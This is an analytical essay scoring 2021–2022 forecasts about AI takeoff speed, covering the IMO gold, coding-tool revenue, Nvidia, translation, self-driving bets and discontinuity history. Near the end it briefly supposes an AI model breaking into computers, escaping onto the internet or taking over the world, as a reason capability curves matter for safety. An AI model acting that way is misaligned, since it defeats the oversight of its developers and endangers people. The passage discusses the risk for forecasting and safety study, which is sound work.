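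Epoch AI went further and argued that people could learn almost nothing from the exam about what AI can do. Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the easiest problems at around 5 and calls a problem rated 50 "brutal". In 2025, the five problems that AI solved were rated 5 to 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

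| AI system | Exam | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | IMO 2024 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Think, May 2025 version | US national olympiad 2025 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version | IMO 2025 | 25 |
| The gold-standard models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | IMO 2025 | 25 |

The gold-standard models therefore solved no problem as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved a year earlier. Their failure on problem 6 is also uninformative, because it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. From this exam, we can conclude only that their limit was somewhere between 25 and 50 in difficulty.

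Public models were also closer to gold than you would guess from their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the hardest of the five, in one of four attempts, each of which was the best of 32 drafts. It earned substantial partial credit on two other problems. After the contest, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles got gold-standard work from the same model by using a better procedure, without extra training.

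This case is persuasive about the difficulty of the problems, but an earlier forecast weakens the conclusion that little had changed. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a specialised system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. It gave a language model only a 5% chance of either solving problem 3 or 6 or finding a truly creative solution. Solving five of the six problems requires solving 3 or 6, so the forecast implied at most a 5% chance that a language model would solve five, and two did. This was partly luck, because problem 3, usually one of the two hardest, was unusually easy in 2025. Even so, someone who followed these systems closely had expected a specialised system to win the gold.

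The kind of system that won the medal matters more than the medal itself. A specialised prover with separate methods for geometry and inequalities could have won the bet for Yudkowsky, but people would have learned little from it about AI in general. OpenAI's model was not built that way, according to its developers. A program can't mark an ordinary-language proof by comparing the answer with a key, so training a model to write one is harder than training it to get the right number. Epoch AI also thought the real gain was in writing proofs. The models had one submission for each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Such reliability would be useful in any field where experts can recognise good work but no program can check it.

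One reasonable objection is that mathematics is among the easiest of these fields, because people can, in principle, translate a proof into formal language and have a computer check it. Skill at proofs may not carry over to running a project or a laboratory. OpenAI published the proofs but not enough about the training for outsiders to judge whether it does.

The models' solutions to problem 1 suggest an extension of what earlier models could do more than a new ability. The problem concerns lines that cover a triangle of points. For larger triangles, a person can see that one of the lines must run along a side, and that removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, while the gold-standard models used paragraphs of algebra. No public model solved the problem. Epoch AI suspected that the new models had no better spatial intuition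 and had worked long enough to get around the lack of it.

### Sooner or more sudden?

AI arriving sooner than expected is easy to confuse with AI arriving more suddenly than expected, but progress can be fast and steady, or slow for decades and then abrupt. One commenter on the bet thought that people conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. An AI success that came earlier than he expected could therefore look like evidence against both views.

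An early takeoff is somewhat more likely to be sudden, because it leaves less time for the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires. We can estimate the size of this effect from his own figures. Suppose he thought a sudden takeoff was 50% likely if transformative AI arrived by 2040 and 23% likely otherwise. With a 25% chance of arrival by 2040, that averages to his overall 30%. Raising the chance of arrival by 2040 to 40% raises the chance of a sudden takeoff to only 34%. Even if he had started from the same 30% but thought every arrival by 2040 would be sudden, it would rise to only 44%. To reach 50%, he also had to treat the gold medal as direct evidence that takeoff will be sudden.

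The way the gold came about offers little direct evidence of that kind. AI had come within a point of gold a year earlier, though under easier conditions. Wei described the gold as one more step in a series. He estimated that AI had moved from problems that take the best humans about six seconds to problems that take one minute, then ten, then a hundred. Several companies reached gold at the same time, and none had a method that put it well ahead of the others.

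The rise on MATH from 7% to 50% in less than a year looks more like a jump, but Christiano's view allows jumps in neglected areas, and MATH was a new test that few groups had worked on. Steinhardt attributed the next large gain, of about 18 points, to several ordinary causes: a larger model, more training data and practice at writing solutions step by step.

A reader who shared Christiano's 30% before the gold medal has good reason to raise it to about 34%, but little reason to go as high as 50%. His other announced change, from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040, is better supported, because he had misjudged how soon AI could handle long chains of difficult reasoning, as had most other forecasters.

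## How have the other forecasts of 2021 and 2022 turned out?

Most of the other forecasts were about products and money, and Christiano made most of them. AI revenue and investment have climbed steeply, as he expected, but he greatly underestimated the pace of coding tools and was wrong about Nvidia. Yudkowsky seldom gave a competing number, so few of the results are strong evidence for one view of takeoff over the other.

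Christiano warned that his forecasts on translation and self-driving would be fairly easy to beat because he was giving them without much thought. Several of the revenue figures below date from early 2026 and are probably too low now.

| Forecast | Made by | What happened | Had the other side predicted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools earn under $10 million a year at first, then double yearly | Christiano | One product alone passed $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 | Yudkowsky would have bet on any other outcome |
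| Nvidia loses its price premium and falls behind other AI-exposed firms | Christiano | Its profit margin rose and its shares far outran TSMC's | No |
| The value of machine translation grows nearer twofold than tenfold a year | Christiano | Hard to score, since general chatbots now do much of the work | Yudkowsky allowed for large jumps in use |
| Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 (one in three) | Christiano | It did not | No number |
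| AI revenue reaches a few hundred billion dollars a year without a break | Christiano | Growing steadily, but the leading AI developers were still at tens of billions in early 2026 | Yudkowsky doubted that regulation left room for it |
| Trillions of dollars go into AI, largely in hope of later profit | Christiano | US data center spending alone is about $840 billion a year | Yes |
| AI companions earn $1 billion a year before cars can drive themselves anywhere | Yudkowsky | Neither had clearly happened by early 2026 | Christiano asked for a clearer definition |
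| Neural networks are perhaps as common by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005 | Yudkowsky | ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 | Yes, Christiano expected wider adoption |
| World output doubles in four years | Yudkowsky, as likelier on Christiano's view | Not so far | Christiano expected it, but later |
| Fairly good programmers earn $10 million a year | Yudkowsky, as likelier on Christiano's view | No | Christiano did not expect it either |
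| A company spends $10 trillion training one model | Yudkowsky, as likelier on Christiano's view | No | Christiano did not expect it before AI became dangerous |

### Coding tools: steep, but was it smooth?

Christiano's forecast was about Codex, which powered GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022. In January 2024 GitHub's owner, Microsoft, reported 1.3 million paying subscribers, who would have brought in at least $130 million a year at the cheapest individual price. In November 2025, two newer products, Anysphere's Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, each reached annualized revenue of $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

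| Date | Forecast, starting at $10 million in June 2022 | Revenue of leading products, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $30 million | At least $130 million (Copilot) |
| November 2025 | $107 million | $2 billion (Cursor and Claude Code) |
| February 2026 | $127 million | Over $2.5 billion (Claude Code alone) |

If revenue began at $10 million, it grew by a factor of about five a year until January 2024 and nearly four and a half a year from then until November 2025. The second factor is too low because the later total excludes Copilot. So Christiano's forecast that revenue would double each year assumed less than half the true growth factor, and within four years it was too low by a factor of about twenty.

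Yudkowsky would have won his proposed bet against Christiano's curve. But his side also included stagnation, so winning would have shown only that Christiano's forecast was too narrow. Yudkowsky was more specific when he told Christiano that, if he had to bet on a big jump in income somewhere, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as Codex or AI companions, and coding tools fit that description well.

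Whether their revenue jumped depends on whether one looks at a single product or the whole group. Claude Code reached a billion-dollar revenue run rate about six months after its general release, which is abrupt for a single product. The group's revenue grew at a similar rate in both periods. Three data points can't rule out jumps between them, but they look more like a steep exponential than a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

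Yudkowsky and Christiano considered a bet in which Christiano would win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. They never agreed on how to measure this. Christiano thought the size of the steps would depend partly on arbitrary decisions about release dates, and that slow adoption by programmers could hide a jump in ability. For translation, he suggested checking whether most of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came in years when the value less than tripled. Coding tools fail that test because their revenue more than tripled in a typical year, though they pass if "smooth" means growing at a steady rate.

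A steep smooth curve is therefore weak evidence for either side. It fits Christiano's picture of AI as a growing industry. In their September talks, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came to describe the disagreement as "industry" versus "innovation". Christiano thought innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow, and he considered deep learning a stereotypical example of an industry scaling up. Yudkowsky was thinking of a single invention that bypasses the economy, which good sales of coding tools do not rule out.

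Christiano's standard for a surprise was a payoff far larger than the spending behind it. Claude Code doesn't meet that standard. It was earning $1 billion a year, but Anthropic raised $13 billion in a September 2025 funding round, so the payoff was not out of proportion to the investment.

The growth rate matters more than the smoothness of the curve for how much time people have to react. A business earning $2 billion a year takes nine years to reach $1 trillion if its revenue doubles annually, and about four if it grows 4.4-fold. Growth could hardly continue at the faster rate for that long, but the comparison shows that smooth growth can still leave people about half the time to react that Christiano's forecast implied.

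### Nvidia kept its lead

In 2021, Christiano believed that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He expected this markup to shrink and buyers eventually to move away from Nvidia's type of chip. He had already lost a version of this bet over the previous year, when the semiconductor shares he held instead of Nvidia rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He said this only made him like the bet more for the coming year, and he was happy to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips.

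He was right for a year, and by September 2022 Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third. Then ChatGPT came out, and demand for AI chips rose sharply. By late October 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth about nine times as much as in September 2021, and TSMC's about two and a half times as much. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to 75% in the year ending in January 2025. It stayed above 70% the year after.

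The move away from Nvidia has begun on a smaller scale. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Christiano had thought TPUs were about as good as Nvidia's chips, perhaps slightly worse, and had earlier expected Google to compete harder for this market. His "eventual" prediction could still come true, but he was wrong that the premium would shrink in the near term.

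Yudkowsky made no counter-forecast, but he had said that such a long-lasting lead did not sound like Christiano's world, and that TSMC and Intel had both held advantages while rivals spent billions. Nvidia's lead is now another example, and it weakens the idea that competition quickly closes a large gap. It does not show that a newcomer can leap ahead of a crowded field, because Nvidia was already in front.

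### Translation got better and much cheaper

Christiano guessed in 2021 that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year. Doubling every year would have brought that to $3.2 billion in 2026, and growing tenfold every year would have brought it to $10 trillion, which nobody expected. The disagreement was about whether any single year would bring a huge leap. Christiano gave about a 60% chance that most of the growth would come in years when the value less than tripled.

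This forecast is now almost impossible to score because people translate with chatbots that also write, program and answer questions, and nobody pays separately for the translation. Google also offers its translation service free for most uses. Yudkowsky had expected something like this, and said that translation might produce enormous economic value even if competition or a free Google product kept profits low. Christiano also expected low revenue.

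Christiano made a more precise forecast in his November conversation with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was a system about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker who listens and then types the translation as fast as possible. He thought voice translation would probably work too, with more delay, but would not yet be part of ordinary video calls. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead, translation to cost about one cent a word, and total revenue to be in the tens of millions of dollars a year.

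He was roughly right about quality. In 2024 OpenAI released a voice mode that could interpret between two speakers. But Google did not have the lead he expected. Its video-call service got live speech translation only in 2025, and in the main academic translation contest of 2024, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of the eleven language pairs. Investors also valued the translation company DeepL at $2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with tens of millions of dollars in revenue for the whole field.

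Christiano's largest error was in the price. Translating a word with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, cost about 0.002 cents, several hundred times less than he had guessed. Yudkowsky had asked about a price closer to GPT-3's, which was already about 0.01 cents a word, and Christiano had said he was happy to use that instead.

Christiano expected developers to train a big language model and then refine it on translations, and eventually to rely on one giant model for most languages. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 must already understand language well enough to translate excellently, if somebody could find out how to use that knowledge. Both were right, so the result does not favor either of them.

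### Self-driving cars and AI companions

Christiano's forecast for self-driving cars in 2024 had several parts:

- There was a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving.
- If it did, Tesla would probably be worth more than $3 trillion, and there was a two-in-three chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would also have reached many cities.
- If Tesla did not, there was a 10% chance that Waymo would have reached about half of the big American cities.

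He therefore gave a 60% chance (two thirds of 90%) that neither company would get that far, and neither did. Tesla's system still required a driver to watch the road, and the company added "Supervised" to the system's name that spring. Waymo carried the general public without drivers in only three metropolitan areas. A forecaster who gave Tesla a 5% chance would have gained half a bit of evidence over Christiano, but Yudkowsky gave no figure.

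Yudkowsky forecast that AI companions, which he called "waifutech", would earn $1 billion a year before AI had the freedom of the road. He called this a sheer impression and said he would not be surprised if companions already earned that much in China. Christiano asked what freedom of the road meant and suggested comparing the dates at which services like Waymo's reached a given revenue.

The cars were ahead by Christiano's version. In early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week, which comes to about $400 million a year at $20 a ride. The market tracker Appfigures had estimated that dedicated companion apps would take in about $120 million in 2025. That estimate covers spending through Apple's and Google's app stores, so it leaves out web subscriptions, much of the Chinese market, and people who use a general chatbot as a companion. Yudkowsky's version was still undecided,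 because Waymo's cars drove only within areas the company had prepared.

He also imagined what the world might look like ten years later if AGI had not arrived. It had self-driving cars in many countries, a "super Codex", and AI companions that were a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic. The coding tools came early and the moral panic is well under way, but the companion industry would have to grow a great deal to reach that size by 2031.

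### Revenue and investment

Christiano thought AI revenue could rise "pretty seamlessly" to a few hundred billion dollars a year, simply because companies would redirect money they already spent on research and development. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026. The growth was unusually even, but the two companies' combined revenue was still about a tenth of what Christiano described.

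Nvidia's sales to data centers, about $194 billion in the year ending in January 2026, come closer. But these sales are mostly a cost to the companies providing AI, and they count as AI revenue only if the hardware is included. Investors hoping for future returns, rather than customers, have paid much of that cost.

This is one of the few cases where Yudkowsky had clearly expected something else. Christiano described trillions of dollars going into AI, largely in the hope of future profit, with revenue probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky called that scenario "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He argued that small improvements fail in the economy and that only inventions strong enough to get around the authorities succeed. His example was that a slightly better version of the digital payment system e-gold would have been illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. He thought investment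 in AI would rise quickly only if AI could make huge profits that regulators could not block.

Investment rose anyway, and at $840 billion a year, American data center spending passes a trillion dollars in a little over fourteen months. Revenue is far below the trillions, so only half of Christiano's description has come true. The day after their talk, Yudkowsky also said a trillion dollars might go into AI without reaching the system that mattered. The spending still favors Christiano, because his argument depends on investors seeing powerful AI coming and paying for it in advance, as they have done.

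Adoption was also faster than Yudkowsky imagined. He thought neural networks could "perhaps" become as common by 2035 as computers had been in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, ten years before his date. But much of this use is in writing, programming and conversation, which few regulations restrict, so his claim that regulation will keep AI out of medicine, housing and transport has been tested much less.

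### Events nobody expected soon

Yudkowsky named the last three events in the table in a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano accepted only the four-year doubling. He did not expect that many programmers would ever earn $10 million a year, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered packages worth over $100 million, but only to a few leading AI researchers during a bidding war. At the present rate, total American data center spending would take about twelve years to reach $10 trillion. Neither man expected the programmer salaries or the $10 trillion model soon, so the fact that neither has happened is not evidence for either man's view.

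Christiano suggested a weaker version. He assumed that he considered $1 billion training runs much more likely than Yudkowsky did, though he did not think such a run would refute anyone's worldview. Neither of them gave a probability.

A reader commenting on the transcript of the September conversation asked both camps for predictions that could be checked by roughly 2026. Another reader, who leaned towards Christiano's view, gave seven and said it would be very disappointing if fewer than five came true.

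Some of these forecasts have done well. The reader predicted that AI would do at least half of the programming that people did in 2019, and by early 2026 Google's parent company said that coding agents were writing about half of its code. The reader also predicted that humanoid household robots would be on sale but limited and rare, and the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 one in October 2025. Another prediction was that chatbots would regularly pass Turing tests. In five-minute tests at the University of California, San Diego, in 2025, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, though the reader had in mind competent judges and half an hour. World economic growth stayed on trend, as the reader predicted.

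The prediction that 10–70% of American car trips would be self-driving was badly wrong, and no AI system had mastered nearly every video game by the start of 2026. Another prediction on the list, that some occupations would see large job losses, is hard to score because companies rename jobs.

The reader who had asked for predictions offered to bet against four of the seven, but the definitions caused problems. For instance, the list's author tried to make the economic forecast more precise by predicting that a reputable institution would credit AI with adding at least 0.5% to output. The other reader found that the accounting firm PwC had already credited AI with $2 trillion in 2018, more than 2% of world output. Many of the other predictions had similar problems, and none of them distinguished the gradual view from the sudden one.

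### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

A bet from April 2022 had much clearer terms. A forum post had claimed a better than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities, and had urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this claim in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one would happen by a given date.

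They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and three to one in their own favor for 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the later one. Each would win if at least two of the seven events happened by the relevant date.

| Achievement | Position at the January 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Averages were well above 80%, but errors in the answer key make some subjects doubtful |
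| A training run using 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Not clearly met |
| Over 90% on the MATH contest problems without a calculator | Met by January 2025 |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Unsettled, as leading developers now report other tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
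| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met |

The takers therefore won both bets in July 2025, when the Olympiad gold became the second clear success. Barnett and Besiroglu had already conceded, and both paid. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023.

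Barnett conceded before any of the seven conditions had clearly been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but OpenAI had not shown that it passed 80% in every subject. Readers were also claiming that a planned British supercomputer would meet the spending condition, and Barnett had to explain that the money must be spent on a single training run. He did not look forward to years of people claiming too early that the bet had been won.

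His confidence had been falling since the summer of 2022, when a Google model scored 50% on MATH. He then put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. With those chances and the odds he had accepted, he would expect to break even on each bet.

Barnett later reviewed the conditions and was shocked by his own reasoning. He had trusted descriptions of MATH as very hard, but when he downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. The 2021 record on MATH had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. Spending on training runs would have passed his threshold if the existing trend had continued for three and a half more years. The programming test accepted some incorrect programs. For the Tesla condition, he had not realised that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He still thought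 he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

Other people did no better. One reader who worked with robots predicted that almost none of the seven would happen by 2030 and ruled out an Olympiad gold by then, while another expected all seven by 2024. The terms also left room for argument over whether a model had seen test problems in training. In 2024 a commenter cited a paper in which models did worse on altered versions of MATH problems. Another replied that changing the numbers in a problem often makes it harder for humans too, so the result was only some evidence of cheating.

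The bet had a more basic weakness as a reply to the original post, because someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance could reasonably refuse an even bet, as one commenter pointed out. Barnett answered that the bet's conditions fell well short of AGI, so that person should give them much more than a 30% chance. He thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but that it was worth taking at three-to-one odds as long as his chance of winning was above 25%.

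Barnett chose benchmarks for this bet so that people could take either side whether they expected a sudden or a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that even someone who expected AI to have almost no economic effect before AGI would expect it to do well on tests first. He did not believe in a sudden takeoff, and losing the bet gave him no reason to change his mind.

Each condition also depended only on whether AI reached a threshold by a certain date. If the best MATH score had stayed at 7% until December 2025 and then jumped to 95% overnight, it would have met the condition just as its actual climb did, although the jump would have been far better evidence that takeoff will be sudden.

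After Barnett conceded, a commenter argued that he should now accept the original claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay this transformation, though he thought the single most likely date for it was in the mid-2030s. The first two conditions that AI met were mathematics tests, and the robot and car conditions were still unmet when the 2026 deadline passed. These results fit Barnett's view that AI could pass exams well before it transforms human life, which people on either side of the takeoff debate can accept.

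## Has AI progress been smooth where it can be measured?

AI's scores on the standard measures have mostly followed steady curves, which have become much steeper since 2024. Scores also rose abruptly that year, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, but no model appears to have scored many years ahead of the earlier trend on any of these measures. Christiano expected this, and Yudkowsky's view allowed for it. They disagreed more about whether anyone can use such curves to predict when AI will gain an important ability.

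### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, finished in 2020) gives an example of how to measure a discontinuity in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention came 95 years early.

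size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

The same method works for a measure that grows exponentially, by counting doublings. If the measure normally doubles every two years and then grows 32-fold in one year, it has doubled five times. That is normally ten years of progress, so the discontinuity is nine years.

The group called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point could not plausibly belong to it. The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858, for example, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. A curve that was already bending upwards fits the earlier ships better,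 and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and twelve had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events, described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), caused all the large, robust jumps.

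| Year | Event | Record it broke | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The Great Eastern | Largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Fastest short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | The same, after the first cable failed | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
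| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Fastest Atlantic crossing | 351 (military loads) |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Fastest military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBCO | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

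Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true rate for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of a broader list of 50 technologies, or 24%, though it checked each one in less detail. Large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in the average trend that AI Impacts studied. Both AI trends it examined were smooth by its standard, since neither chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 nor image-recognition results from 2010 to 2012, which include AlexNet, had a jump of ten years. The image-recognition finding is weak because the group had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

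Some of the ten cases support Yudkowsky's argument that a smooth improvement can have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther year by year after 1903, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, Grace explains, planes were far faster than ships, so the record jumped. Other cases look less impressive on a different measure. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than other explosives of the same weight, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

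Counting in years also sets a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. Until 2024, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every seven months. Ten years at that rate is a little over 17 doublings, or a factor of about 170,000, so a jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take 85 working years would count as only a ten-year discontinuity. Alignment researchers would care about much smaller jumps, so the rarity of ten-year jumps is little reassurance.

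### The EfficientZero argument

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky cited a new result that he thought would, if true, falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play on each. Its median score was 116% of the human level, compared with about 41% for the best earlier program. EfficientZero was an improved version of DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames of play. By Yudkowsky's count, EfficientZero had needed only 100,000 frames.

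Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the score was only 2.8 times the previous best, which did not seem like a huge leap to him. Yudkowsky answered that a ratio of scores means little, and that what matters is how much more practice the older program would need to reach the same score. This was the right measure, but the paper's first author told Yudkowsky by email that the team had not tested it because of the cost. The independent writer Gwern Branwen extended a line on one of the paper's graphs and guessed that MuZero would need about four times as much practice.

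Christiano was willing to believe the fourfold figure. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the previous year's best method, which had been perhaps a fourfold improvement on the one before. Improvements of fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years would not be a sudden jump. Holden Karnofsky was confused that the argument had continued after this, because he had assumed Yudkowsky meant something more like four, two and a hundred. Yudkowsky agreed that the argument should have paused there. He called a fourfold gain over two years the standard speed of software improvement, though he thought a tenfold gain could produce the jumpy progress he had in mind.

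They also disagreed about how hard DeepMind had tried. Christiano said he would be surprised if DeepMind had worked seriously on learning from so little play, failed, and then lost to a project of similar size. In that case he might have given the newcomers only a 10–20% chance of big progress. Richard Ngo, another participant, expected Yudkowsky to object that DeepMind considers both Atari and efficient learning important for reaching AGI, so any neglect of them was a problem for Christiano's view. Christiano replied that learning these games in two hours was an uninteresting goal with almost no economic value. Later evidence supported him. A DeepMind contact of the researcher Beth Barnes said the company had tried the key idea before it cared about learning from little data, found no benefit and dropped it. DeepMind then published similar work within days.

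On 26 November Christiano claimed some credit because the gain had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had a similar result, and DeepMind had not cared much about the measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these three things had been true. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news, since authors tend to present their results in the most exciting way. He had also described MuZero's line of research as the part of AI closest to general intelligence, but the most general systems since then have been language models, which come from a much busier part of the field.

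Jumps are rare even on Yudkowsky's view, so it takes a long record to tell his view from Christiano's. Suppose, as an invented example, that Yudkowsky expects a big jump in some important part of AI every two years on average, and Christiano expects one every ten years. A year without a jump then has a 61% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 90% chance on Christiano's, which favors Christiano by only about 1.5 to one. Five such years in a row would favor him by about seven to one. About five years have passed since 2021, but nobody agreed then what would count as a jump.

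A jump also might not have looked like one at the time. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky he thought things were more likely to go wrong through an innovation that made an impossible step possible but expensive than through a tenfold gain on some measure. In one version of this scenario, the innovation at first looks like an ordinary 20% improvement.

### GPT-3 and the smooth curve

The same disagreement arose over GPT-3, whose abilities surprised many people in 2020. Matthew Barnett plotted the record scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text used to test how well language models predict the next word. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but Barnett thought ordinary progress would have reached its score in another year or two. He therefore considered it a discontinuity, but not a shocking one.

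Gwern replied that GPT-3 impressed people because it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, not because of its prediction error, and that nothing on Barnett's curve had indicated this ability would appear. He said that a model with an error of 0.95 bits per character is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful, but that no one could have known those values in advance. He argued that a forecaster who relies on the curve can extend it, but can't say at what error a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, or which ability will appear next.

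He also objected to treating the trend as an explanation. In his view, progress consists of many S-shaped curves, one for each method, and the overall trend stays straight only if somebody finds a new method before the old one stops improving. For example, programs that play Go by search alone had stalled before AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo's strength can be plotted as continuing an earlier trend.

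Barnett conceded that he could not name anyone who had predicted GPT-3's particular abilities in 2018, but he thought this only counted against gradualists who had predicted something else. He found it a bit suspicious that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure and the jumpy one always hard. Researchers had also studied how prediction error relates to things people care about. In a Google study of chatbots, human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were improved almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. Barnett expected most abilities to improve in the same way, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic, and invited Yudkowsky to pick an ability that would not and bet on it.

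Yudkowsky thought gradualists were misleading people by pointing to a smooth underlying trend and then asking them to expect smooth changes in what AI can do. Christiano called this accusation "totally bogus". He was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky replied that qualitative milestones are very hard to define in advance.

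In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It earns a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Progress is equally fast in both years, and someone who later found the right measure would draw a smooth curve.

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* reports that chess engines improved by about 50 Elo rating points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. By the standard Elo formula, that reversal requires a gain of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year, so either engines improved faster than average in that decade or the percentages are rough. Even 15 years is short compared with the history of computer chess. But chess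 had a rating scale that included humans, so anyone could have extended the trend to estimate roughly when computers would win. Nobody has such a scale for an AI's ability to break out of a laboratory or take over the world.

Gwern was right that people can't predict from a curve of prediction error which abilities are coming, and Barnett was right that GPT-3 was not far ahead of its time. Gwern's point matters more for safety, because a developer who knows that next year's model will predict text 5% better still has to test what it can do.

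### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

The explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, distinguishes two meanings of "emergent". The older sense covers every ability of a language model, because developers design only the network and the training procedure and then discover what the model can do. The newer sense covers only abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger.

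In 2022 the Google researcher Jason Wei and colleagues documented 137 sudden abilities, including several kinds of arithmetic and reasoning. Small models did no better than chance on these tasks, but scores rose sharply above a certain model size. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that much of this suddenness came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

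To see how such a rule creates a jump, suppose an answer is ten symbols long, the model gets each symbol right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

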